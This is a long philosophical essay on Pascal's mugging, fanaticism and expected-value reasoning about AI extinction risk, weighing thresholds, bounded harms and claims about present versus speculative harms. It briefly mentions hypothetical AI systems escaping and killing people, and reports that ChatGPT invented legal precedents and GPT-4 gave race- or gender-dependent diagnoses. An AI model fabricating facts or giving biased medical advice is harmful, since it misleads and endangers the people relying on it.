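Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 blog post, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Bostrom's 2009 version replaced the threat with a promise. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells that version, in which a stranger from the "Seventh Dimension" asks Pascal for ten livres and promises a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return.

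Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion (10^−15). A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, so paying is worth 10^−15 × 10^18 = 1,000 happy days on average, which is a bargain. If Pascal lowers the chance to 10^−21, the offer is worth only about a minute and a half of happiness. If the stranger then multiplies the promise by a million, it is worth 1,000 days again. However low a probability Pascal names, the stranger can easily promise enough to offset it.

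Pascal could escape by setting the probability to exactly zero, but under the usual rule for learning from evidence, nothing could then raise it. As Kosonen points out, Pascal would have to keep denying that the Seventh Dimension exists even after visiting it.

Repeating the gamble doesn't help either. In another of Kosonen's cases, Satan visits Pascal every fifty years and offers to toss a biased coin. Heads brings paradise to a vast number of planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torture. Over 20 million offers, the chance of heads ever coming up is one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than anyone could write down, but Satan makes the prize large enough to compensate. Pascal accepts every time, and people almost certainly suffer for a billion years. An insurer multiplies probability by loss because the results average out over many policies, but here refusing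 almost certainly turns out better in the long run.

Philosophers call Pascal's attitude fanaticism. It is the view that for any probability p above zero and any finite value u, there is some value U so large that a probability p of getting U, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting u for certain. For harms, it implies that a 10^−30 chance of a large enough catastrophe is worse than the certain deaths of a billion people. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad things can get is committed to fanaticism.

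The mugging can work with limited stakes, but the limit has to be very high. If the stranger could kill at most 8.2 billion people, a threat with a probability of 10^−15 would amount to about eight millionths of an expected death, and the stranger could not increase that figure by threatening more people.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The oldest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 for the St Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4. Yet the expected winnings are infinite, because every possible result adds $1 to them (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8 and so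 on). In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends applying Bernoulli's rule however much is at stake.

Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, names Condorcet and Borel among many scholars who treated events of high probability as practically certain. Kosonen collects some proposed thresholds for what to ignore. The last column below shows the expected deaths from a risk of human extinction exactly at each threshold:

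| Who | Threshold | Where it comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | 820,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Extra chance of dying within a day at 47 compared with 37 | About 57,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^−16) | Chance of about 50 tails in a row | 0.000004 |

Monton's threshold is so low that it makes no practical difference to someone who counts only people alive today, but Buffon's and Condorcet's make a large difference. The AI research programme that competed with vaccinations lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million, which was worth 8,000 lives on average. Under either Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, its value would be zero.

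Whether a risk falls below a threshold can also depend on how an analyst divides it. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, which comes to 8.2 million expected deaths. That probability is above Buffon's threshold, so the analyst counts the risk. But the analyst could divide the same risk into a thousand parts, each with a probability of one in a million, according to which company builds the system, when it escapes and how it kills people. Every part would then fall below the threshold, and the analyst would ignore the whole risk even though the danger hadn't changed. Monton's threshold has the same weakness, although the analyst would need more than 2 trillion parts.

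The analyst could add together the probabilities of all the ways of reaching the same outcome. Kosonen discusses a version of this in which outcomes count as the same if they are equally good or bad. But a catastrophe in March would kill a slightly different number of people than one in April, so an analyst who treats these as different outcomes still has a thousand small risks.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a better fix, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small probability at each end, and uses what it cuts off only to break ties. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, it removes a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 risk and leaves about 7.4 million expected deaths, however finely anyone divides the risk. But it gives strange results near the cutoff. A chance of creating 10^80 lives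 is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is a trillionth of a percent below the cutoff and the second is just above it.

Kosonen adds that people who discount tails can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, through a series of trades that each look reasonable. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either still gives fanatical verdicts or makes preferences circular. For example, a threshold of 0.00001 still gives the fanatical verdict that any certain benefit is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some greater one.

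Small risks can also add up to a larger one. Suppose a thousand companies each train an AI system that has an independent one in a million chance of killing everyone. Each company rounds its risk down to zero, but their combined risk is almost 1 in 1,000. Kosonen gives the example of someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys the noise and has a negligible chance of being hit, so under the rule the shot is good for each of them, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

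A company that ignores its risk also has no reason to reduce it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one with the same probability. Under Buffon's rule, a company would treat a 1 in 20,000 risk of causing extinction the same as a 1 in 20 million risk.

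Some defenders therefore look at more than the size of the probability. Rethink Priorities separates low objective chances, such as those of winning a lottery, from low credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works. Someone could round down only the second sort, which would dismiss the mugger's claim while still counting the chance of winning a lottery. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a rule for ignoring negligible risks that doesn't set a probability threshold. Either approach needs a standard beyond the size of the probability for deciding which fears about AI are too poorly supported to count.

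### Limiting how bad a harm can be

Another way out is to put a limit on badness. According to Kosonen, the standard axioms of expected utility theory actually require such a limit. For illustration, let the severity of a disaster that kills n people be:

n / (n + 10 billion)

One death then has a severity of about 10^−10, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people have a severity of 0.45, and no disaster can reach 1. A threat with a probability of 10^−15 can therefore never be worse than a hundred-thousandth of an ordinary death, so the mugger's argument fails no matter how many people the threat covers.

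The limit also makes very large harms almost indistinguishable. Raising a death toll from 10^16 to 10^17 adds 90 quadrillion deaths, but on this scale they add only as much severity as the first 9,000 deaths. A 90% chance of 10^16 deaths (severity 0.9) ranks as less severe than the certain deaths of 100 billion people (severity 0.91), although its expected death toll is 90,000 times as high. A different formula would produce the same kind of results at different numbers. The limit has the same fault as a risk assessment that gives its top grade to everything above a million deaths, though the top of this scale is much higher.

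More strangely, Beckstead and Thomas find that if the limit applies to the badness of the whole universe, the importance of what people do on Earth depends on what has happened elsewhere. Suppose 10^16 people had already died in a disaster in a distant galaxy. On the scale above, killing everyone on Earth would then add less than a hundredth of the badness that one death adds now.

A person could instead keep severity unlimited and apply a risk-averse decision rule. Beckstead and Thomas show that the best-known such rule does not avoid fanaticism by itself.

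### Lower probabilities for larger promises

Pascal could also become more sceptical as the promise grows. If the chance of receiving N happy days were never more than 1 in N, no promise would be worth more than one happy day. But LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* points out that the size of the outcome can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't shrink the probability as fast as the promise can grow. Suppose Pascal halves the probability of a claim for every extra bit of information needed to state it. Changing "10^16 days" to "10^52 days" alters two digits, which adds at most seven bits, so the probability falls by a factor of about 100 while the promise grows by a factor of 10^36. LessWrong also reports a proof by Peter de Blanc that if someone gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could express, and puts no limit on the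 value of certain experiences, their expected utilities are undefined. They then can't use expected utility to decide how to respond to the mugger, or to make any other choice.

A more promising justification is that few people can have power over many others. If 10^16 people depend on one person's choice, a random member of that population has a one in 10^16 chance of being the one who makes it. Strong evidence can overcome such odds. For example, a president with the authority to launch nuclear missiles can be sure of having it. Evidence about the distant future is much weaker, so someone who accepts this reasoning will discount claims to be saving 10^16 future lives far more than claims to be protecting people alive now. They must also accept that some of the discounted claims may be true.

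### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every solution to this problem has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers more trades, and each new ticket is good for ten times as many years and is 99.9% as likely to work as the one before. Each trade looks excellent, since it adds so many years for a tiny extra risk. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

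A theory of value has to take one of three positions on these trades:

- **Recklessness** accepts them all, and so gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity** refuses one of them, and so lets a tiny difference in probability outweigh any increase in the prize, however large.
- **Non-transitivity** accepts each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first, even though each is better than the one before.

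Timidity looks worse in an example about saving lives. A machine has a 10% chance of being activated, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An engineer offers an upgrade that makes it save ten times as many. The upgrade fails in 1% of activations, and the machine then saves 999 people. Almost anyone would accept. Each further upgrade multiplies the number by ten again, but saves one fewer person when it fails. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody when it fails. A timid person who prefers the original machine has to reject one of these upgrades, although each saves at most one fewer person, and only in the unlikely case that it fails.

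Recklessness conflicts with an equally basic principle. Someone who values a St Petersburg game above any finite prize would trade the winnings from one game, whatever they were, for a chance to play another. But the two games are identical before anyone tosses a coin, so neither can be better. The reckless are also likely to become obsessed with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but it spends nearly everything on research into infinite value. It continues even as success looks less and less likely, because the probability never reaches zero.

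Each position also has a version for harms. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about harms is, if anything, harder to defend than timidity about benefits, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A person might accept a limit on how good a long life can be and still reject a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. Timidity, the most convenient way to resist the mugger's promise, is therefore a weaker response to the original threat.

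People can't easily avoid recklessness by being unsure about it, either. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people combine rival theories of value as expected utility theory recommends, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes their own preferences reckless. One could take this as a reason to be reckless or to combine theories differently.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls one of Wilkinson's arguments the Indology argument. It starts from our uncertainty about how much good or bad there was in the lives of people in ancient India. If this uncertainty is so wide that even extreme totals are fairly plausible, then adding a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can do more than a small certain benefit to raise the probability that the world's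 total value exceeds any given level. Someone who wants the best chance of reaching each level therefore has to choose the tiny chance over the certain benefit.

Now suppose historians could find out exactly how good those lives were. With that uncertainty gone, a person who dislikes long shots would go back to the certain benefit, whatever the historians found. People who reject fanaticism must therefore sometimes make a choice they know they would reverse if they learned more.

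This result is awkward, but fanatics are in the same position. They know that, whatever they won in a St Petersburg game, they would want to exchange the winnings for a new game, yet they don't prefer the new game beforehand. Kosonen derives the falsehood of fanaticism from principles very similar to the ones Wilkinson uses to support it. Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has awkward consequences, but not that Pascal should pay.

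### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews made this charge against people who wanted charities to spend money on AI risk. Matthews argued that with some 10^52 future lives at stake, almost any reduction in risk would seem to justify a donation, but nobody knew the effect of a donation precisely enough to do the calculation. Lowering the risk by 10^−17 would save 10^35 lives in expectation, lowering it by 10^−65 would save practically none, and no evidence could show which of these a donation does.

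The usual reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post about Pascal's mugging, objects that people now use the name for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. A 10% risk of extinction is slightly less likely than three heads in a row. It is a thousand times Buffon's threshold, and someone who puts a limit on how bad an outcome can be would still find it terrible. People who think 10% is far too high disagree about the evidence, and the puzzles about tiny probabilities don't support either side.

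Price gives this reply too. Price's main example of the "big bang, low bar" principle is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but they gave way when NASA officials objected, one of whom asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. The seals failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died.

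Price sees that a similar complaint applies to the principle itself, since nothing would ever launch if any imaginable disaster could stop it. Price answers that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are in any case "very far from tiny". The *Challenger* case shows why expertise matters. The engineers could name the part that would fail and the weather that would make it fail, and a manager could have checked both, whereas Pascal has only the stranger's word. Warnings about AI fall somewhere between the two, with detailed arguments and some experiments behind them but no direct experience of the systems in question.

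This reply shows that AI risk deserves attention, but it doesn't fully answer Matthews, who was asking what a donation would achieve. Even if the risk is 10%, a donation might lower it by only 10^−17, or not at all.

### What society can change and what one donor can

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have estimated a lower bound for that effect. According to *Summary*, a forum post about one of Kosonen's papers, they suggest that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Even without counting future generations, that would save an expected 82,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive today, at about $12,000 each. The bound is a judgement, since nobody can measure such a small change.

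One donor's chance of making a difference is much smaller. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a gift of $1,000 lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100 billion. Under Condorcet's threshold, the $1 billion counts but the $1,000 does not. If a million donors each applied that threshold, none would give, and the 82,000 expected lives would be lost. Under Monton's threshold, the smallest gift that counts is five cents.

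Kosonen makes the same point with an asteroid. Many defence systems could each try to stop it, and each has a tiny chance of success, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, the asteroid hits. Kosonen considers telling the operators to look at what the whole group can achieve. An operator's duty would then depend on how many other systems exist, even if the operator can't influence them, and someone would have to decide who belongs to the group. For example, a thousand donors who give $1,000 each lower the risk by one in 100 million, which is still below Condorcet's threshold, but a million donors would lower it by enough to exceed the threshold. Expected value avoids this problem because each gift counts as 0.082 lives saved, and a million gifts count as 82,000.

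Greaves and MacAskill also compare acting on a small chance of preventing a catastrophe to wearing a seat belt or helmet, which does not seem fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. The objection is sound, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, and doing so on every journey removes a much larger risk over a lifetime. The comparison supports easy precautions and modest donations much better than it supports giving up a career or a large part of a country's budget.

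### Kent's conditions

The physicist Adrian Kent has met people who make the opposite mistake from Pascal's by neglecting the size of a possible harm. In 2000 he criticised the safety assessments for colliders that might have created planet-destroying matter, and colleagues resisted the elementary point that a risk matters in proportion to its impact as well as its probability. Even an upper limit as low as 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people alive at the time.

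Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, accepts that the mugging is also a real danger, and sets conditions for trusting a small probability multiplied by a huge impact. People need to be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and to survey other hypotheses for which the product is as large or larger. The upper bound on impact stops anyone from raising the stakes at will, but showing that the product is large would also take a lower bound on the impact.

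Kent's own proposal shows how demanding the conditions are. Kent gives a 1% credence to the idea that measurements beyond quantum theory will make computers much more powerful in the medium term and transform AI, and would like people to make any such discovery before AI systems do. Kent argues that even a credence a thousand times lower would justify the research, unless the mugging problem requires discounting the impact very heavily. But that credence of 1 in 100,000 covers only whether the discovery is possible. The research also has to find it in time, and people have to use it better than AI systems would have done, so the argument stacks improbable claims in the way Thorstad warned about.

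AI safety meets the conditions best when the calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would then mean 8.2 billion deaths, a figure nobody can inflate, and the weak point is Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound on what the money achieves. If the calculation includes 10^52 future lives, the upper bound on the harm depends on guesses about digital minds and the settlement of space.

The survey of other hypotheses is useful even for people who accept the larger number. Kosonen describes a stranger in a pub who says that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes a certain ale is developing the vaccine and will close unless someone buys another pint. Suppose the pint costs $3 and has a 10^−15 chance of saving humanity. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $3 spent on AI safety has a chance of at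 least 3 × 10^−14, thirty times as high. The size of the future does not affect this comparison, because either purchase could save the same people.

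## The opposite complaint: speculative harms outweighing present ones

Many people find it repugnant to multiply probability by harm, because doing so lets an extinction that may never happen outweigh anything AI is doing to people now. This objection has little to do with Pascal's mugger. Some of these critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Others fear that people could use the arithmetic to excuse atrocities, or think it unfair to let someone die to make billions of other people very slightly safer.

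### Distraction from present harms

Jecker and colleagues list five kinds of harm that AI was already doing in 2024: biased decisions, false statements, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Jecker and colleagues also see a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI lead the discussion of its ethics. Carnegie Council suggests that a billionaire whose technology does harm today might fund thinkers who worry about the distant future, in the hope that regulators will focus on that future instead.

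Jecker and colleagues propose a "wide-angle lens" that considers extinction alongside present harms, AI's benefits and other threats to humanity. They assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats, and conclude that the response to AI should be proportionate to the response to those dangers. The assumption is disputable, but the demand for proportion is itself an argument from expected harm, since it compares dangers by how likely and how bad they are.

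Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future systems.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

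Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. One governor's decisions are weak evidence, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to stop an AI takeover, so a team with time for only one project would have to choose.

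The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, contrasts two ways that concern about extinction might affect attention to present harms. If people have a fixed amount of attention for all of AI's effects on society, attention to extinction leaves less for bias and privacy. But alarm about extinction might also increase attention to AI in general, including its present harms. Häggström reports signs that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after two open letters about existential risk, though the release of GPT-4 that spring may have been the cause.

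The best evidence comes from survey experiments with news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people online for three studies. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

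The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | May 2024 (1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK) | June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

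If the headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative, but only one of the seven is. That fall of 0.42 has a P value of 0.051 after correction for the number of hypotheses, just short of the usual threshold for significance. It didn't reappear in June, when the implied 95% confidence interval was about −0.2 to +0.4. The two studies differed, since half the participants in May were British and each rated one randomly chosen harm instead of all of them, so the fall might be real for some readers. The only change that remained significant after correction was the rise of 0.18, which goes against the distraction argument. Participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm also rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale, so they had taken in what they read.

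Ratings are a poor measure of how scarce resources are divided, because a participant can give both bias and extinction ten out of ten, while a foundation with money for one grant has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. The general public may also be the wrong group to study. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

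Even if attention to extinction risk does distract from present harms, that would not show that multiplying probability by magnitude is wrong. Suppose a publicity campaign lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,200 lives on average, but also delays a rule on medical software, which causes 10,000 deaths. An analyst would find that the campaign does more harm than good by comparing the expected harms. Whether the lost attention matters also depends on how likely extinction is. Häggström quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, who calls existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, any attention it gets is wasted, but if the risk is 1%, taking some attention from smaller problems is justified.

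### Permission for atrocities

In a 2016 book, Häggström found it hard to fault Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule reduction in existential risk could be worth more than a million lives, but he was extremely uneasy about politicians acting on it. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the US president that someone in Germany, whose identity and location nobody knows, is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's conclusion literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

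The attack looks justified only if the president counts people who don't yet exist. Germany has about 84 million people. If only people alive today count, removing a one in a million risk saves 8,200 lives on average, so the attack kills about 10,000 times as many people as it saves. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, removing the same risk saves an average of 10 billion lives, about 120 times the death toll.

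The problem remains even if we leave out future generations. If the weapon had a 10% chance of working, stopping it would save 820 million present lives on average, nearly ten times the population of Germany. At the probabilities many AI researchers give for extinction, someone willing to kill could therefore justify mass murder without mentioning the distant future.

The philosopher Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, makes the charge more broadly. Crary argues that if lowering the risk of extinction by a fraction of a percentage point is such a great achievement, it would justify "almost any means", including steps that would soon kill millions. Crary grants that not all longtermists contemplate violence, but thinks that even those who oppose it have few safeguards against it. Crary's deeper objection is to the longtermist method of adding up wellbeing from a detached point of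 view. Recognising an injustice such as racial oppression, Crary argues, requires knowing the history of the institutions behind it, which this point of view leaves out. The method also makes it seem important to ask whether climate change would kill everyone or "only" billions, while people are already dying from it, many of them in groups with long histories of mistreatment.

Crary is right that an expected death toll leaves out who caused the deaths and who profited, but a regulator deciding what to do about a poisonous factory needs to know how many people it will kill as well as who is to blame. Crary's case against counting people who may never exist doesn't apply to the 8.2 billion people alive today. Concern for justice doesn't always mean putting present harms ahead of extinction, because a company that endangers everyone's life for profit is also treating people unjustly.

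*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a forum post, replies that the charge of justifying mass murder applies to every form of consequentialism (theories that judge actions by their results), and that longtermists need not be consequentialists. This is true, but assuming 10^16 future lives makes it much easier to construct cases in which killing millions has the better expected result. The post also cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and suggests that good policies might reduce the risk by 1% to 10%. With figures this high, the argument avoids the accusation of Pascal's mugging, but larger reductions in risk would also appear to justify larger atrocities.

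A better safeguard is a side constraint, a moral limit on what people may do to others no matter how much good would result. Häggström ended up accepting one. A president bound by a constraint against killing innocent people can believe that extinction is the worst possible harm and still refuse to bomb Germany. The constraint still allows ordinary safety work, such as funding research and inspecting laboratories, because that work doesn't involve killing anyone.

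The president should also doubt the calculation. Häggström suggests that destroying Germany might raise the risk of a worldwide nuclear war by more than one in a million. If that war would kill everyone, the attack makes extinction more likely, and a larger future population only strengthens the case against it, because the same 10^16 lives are at stake either way. Such arguments also deserve distrust because leaders have often defended mass killing as necessary for a better future that never came. But doubt is a weaker safeguard than a side constraint, because a confident enough president can dismiss it.

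Milder forms of coercion are harder to judge. Bostrom has explored whether governments might need to watch everyone closely if individuals could easily build weapons of mass destruction. The forum post's reply is that states and large companies create most of the danger, so watching individuals would achieve too little to justify it. That reply could fail if AI makes individuals much more dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues think AI could help small groups, or even one person, make devastating biological weapons.

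### Claims to a tiny reduction in risk

A donor can treat people unfairly without harming anyone. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can afford only one of two projects. The first is an operation that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die. The second is AI security research in a country of 100 million people, where everyone faces a one in a million risk of dying in a single AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk to five in ten million, which saves 100 million × 0.0000005 = 50 lives on average, so its expected value is about five times that of the operation.

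Curran compares what each person stands to gain. Each patient gains near-certain survival, while each of the 100 million gains one chance in two million of being saved. To show why adding up small gains can be wrong, Curran describes a driverless train that is about to kill an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop the train, but doing so will make the passengers very late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop it however many passengers there are, because no passenger suffers the total delay and so none has a complaint comparable to the man's.

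Some philosophers who share this view satisfy the strongest claim and never add claims together. Others allow weaker claims to add up if each is strong enough to be relevant. They might save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one person from death, but they wouldn't let someone die to spare any number of passengers a delay.

Curran tests whether a tiny risk of death is relevant to someone else's almost certain death with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people would agree that Harry must cross, so he can't use that small risk to justify letting the child die. By the same reasoning, the 100 million people can't use their own small risks to justify taking the operation away from the patients.

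A supporter of the research might answer that the 50 lives are just as real as the other ten, even if nobody can name the people in advance. Curran accepts this for independent risks. If each of the 100 million people faced a separate one in a million danger, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save 50 others. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50 people. Arthur would have to tell the patients that it will almost certainly save no one.

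The best reply is that many people think the risk from AI is far higher than one in a million. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and nobody would call the objection trivial. If AI has a 1% or 10% chance of killing everyone within a few years, each living person has an equally serious complaint, and Häggström sees no need to appeal to the interests of people who might live a million years from now.

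The reply works only for actions that remove much of the danger, because Curran measures a claim by how much an action would help. The table uses the current world population, and takes the estimate for $1 billion of safety work from Greaves and MacAskill:

| Action | Each person's gain in the chance of survival | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a 10% risk | 1 in 10 | 820 million |
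| Removing a 1% risk | 1 in 100 | 82 million |
| Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| $1 billion of safety work | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| $1,000 of safety work, in proportion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |

Most people would excuse Harry for not crossing the road if crossing carried a one in ten chance of death, and probably if the chance were one in 100, but few would if it were one in 100,000. By this test, people have strong claims to a policy that removes most of a 10% risk, but only very weak claims to one donor's gift. Their claims to Gowers's reduction fall somewhere in between.

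The table also shows that refusing ever to add up claims is an extreme view. Each of Arthur's patients faces almost certain death, and so has a stronger claim to help than anyone facing a 10% risk. On that view, Arthur should save the ten patients even if the same money could remove a 10% risk of death for everyone on Earth. He also can't justify choosing the patients just because he doesn't expect the research to save anyone, since that would still be true if it had a 49% chance of saving everyone. A rule based only on what he expects would repeat the mistake of planning for the most likely outcome. Curran's argument is more plausible if claims can add up once they are large enough, and Curran acknowledges that some readers will take the example as a reason to reject limits on adding up claims. Such limits might also rule out sensible protection against natural disasters. Curran suspects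 that no moral theory can both protect the man on the track and allow people to work on catastrophic risks.

A company that creates a danger differs from a donor who might reduce one. The taxi passenger is asking the driver not to endanger them, and can object to the full 1% risk. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the language model GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people it might endanger. Giving each of them a veto would stop almost any large project, so Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. The same people also face the danger again with each new model a company releases. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not die out within 35 releases.

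### When both complaints are right

Complaints that people dismiss catastrophes and complaints that they exaggerate them are often about different calculations. An official who treats a 10% chance of extinction as zero because nobody can measure it ignores 820 million expected deaths. A donor who closes a clinic to lower the risk of extinction by 10^−17, because 10^52 people might one day exist, abandons real patients for a benefit nobody can check. A company can make both mistakes if it dismisses the danger from its next system as speculative, then excuses the harm from its current one by pointing to equally speculative benefits. The Carnegie Council similarly warns that promises about mature AI can make today's harms seem worth enduring while hiding long-term risks that may be larger than the benefits.

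The two complaints conflict when an action slightly reduces a credible risk, as in the government's choice between AI research that saves 8,000 lives on average and vaccinations that are certain to save 1,000. If the vaccination drive reaches 10 million people, each person's chance of being saved is only one in 10,000, so nobody has the overwhelming individual claim that each of Arthur's patients has. But 1,000 of them would certainly have died without the vaccine, whereas the research will probably save nobody. Better evidence about AI can't settle this, because people who accept all of these numbers can still disagree about whether to add up the small chances.

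## Rules that replace or modify expected value

A rule of maximising expected lives saved does not allow an official to prefer the vaccinations just because their benefit is certain and the AI research has only a small chance of a vast benefit. Other decision rules allow this preference because they give severe or improbable outcomes a weight that differs from their probability.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a very powerful AI system. Extinction is worth 0, the present 90, and a good future with AI 100. The system has a 6% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings the good future. Building it has an expected value of 0.94 × 100 = 94, while waiting guarantees 90, so a government that maximises expected value lets the company build.

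### Risk-weighted expected utility

Many people would rather wait, and they aren't necessarily making a mistake. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, while at another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species rather than 49, but it seems rational to choose the first.

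The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and looks at the chance of getting at least as far as each one. Let u₁ be the value of the worst outcome, u₂ the next worst and so on up to uₙ, and let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂. The risk-weighted expected utility is:

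REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. It turns each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement has a weight of only 25%, so the outcomes the person can rely on matter most.

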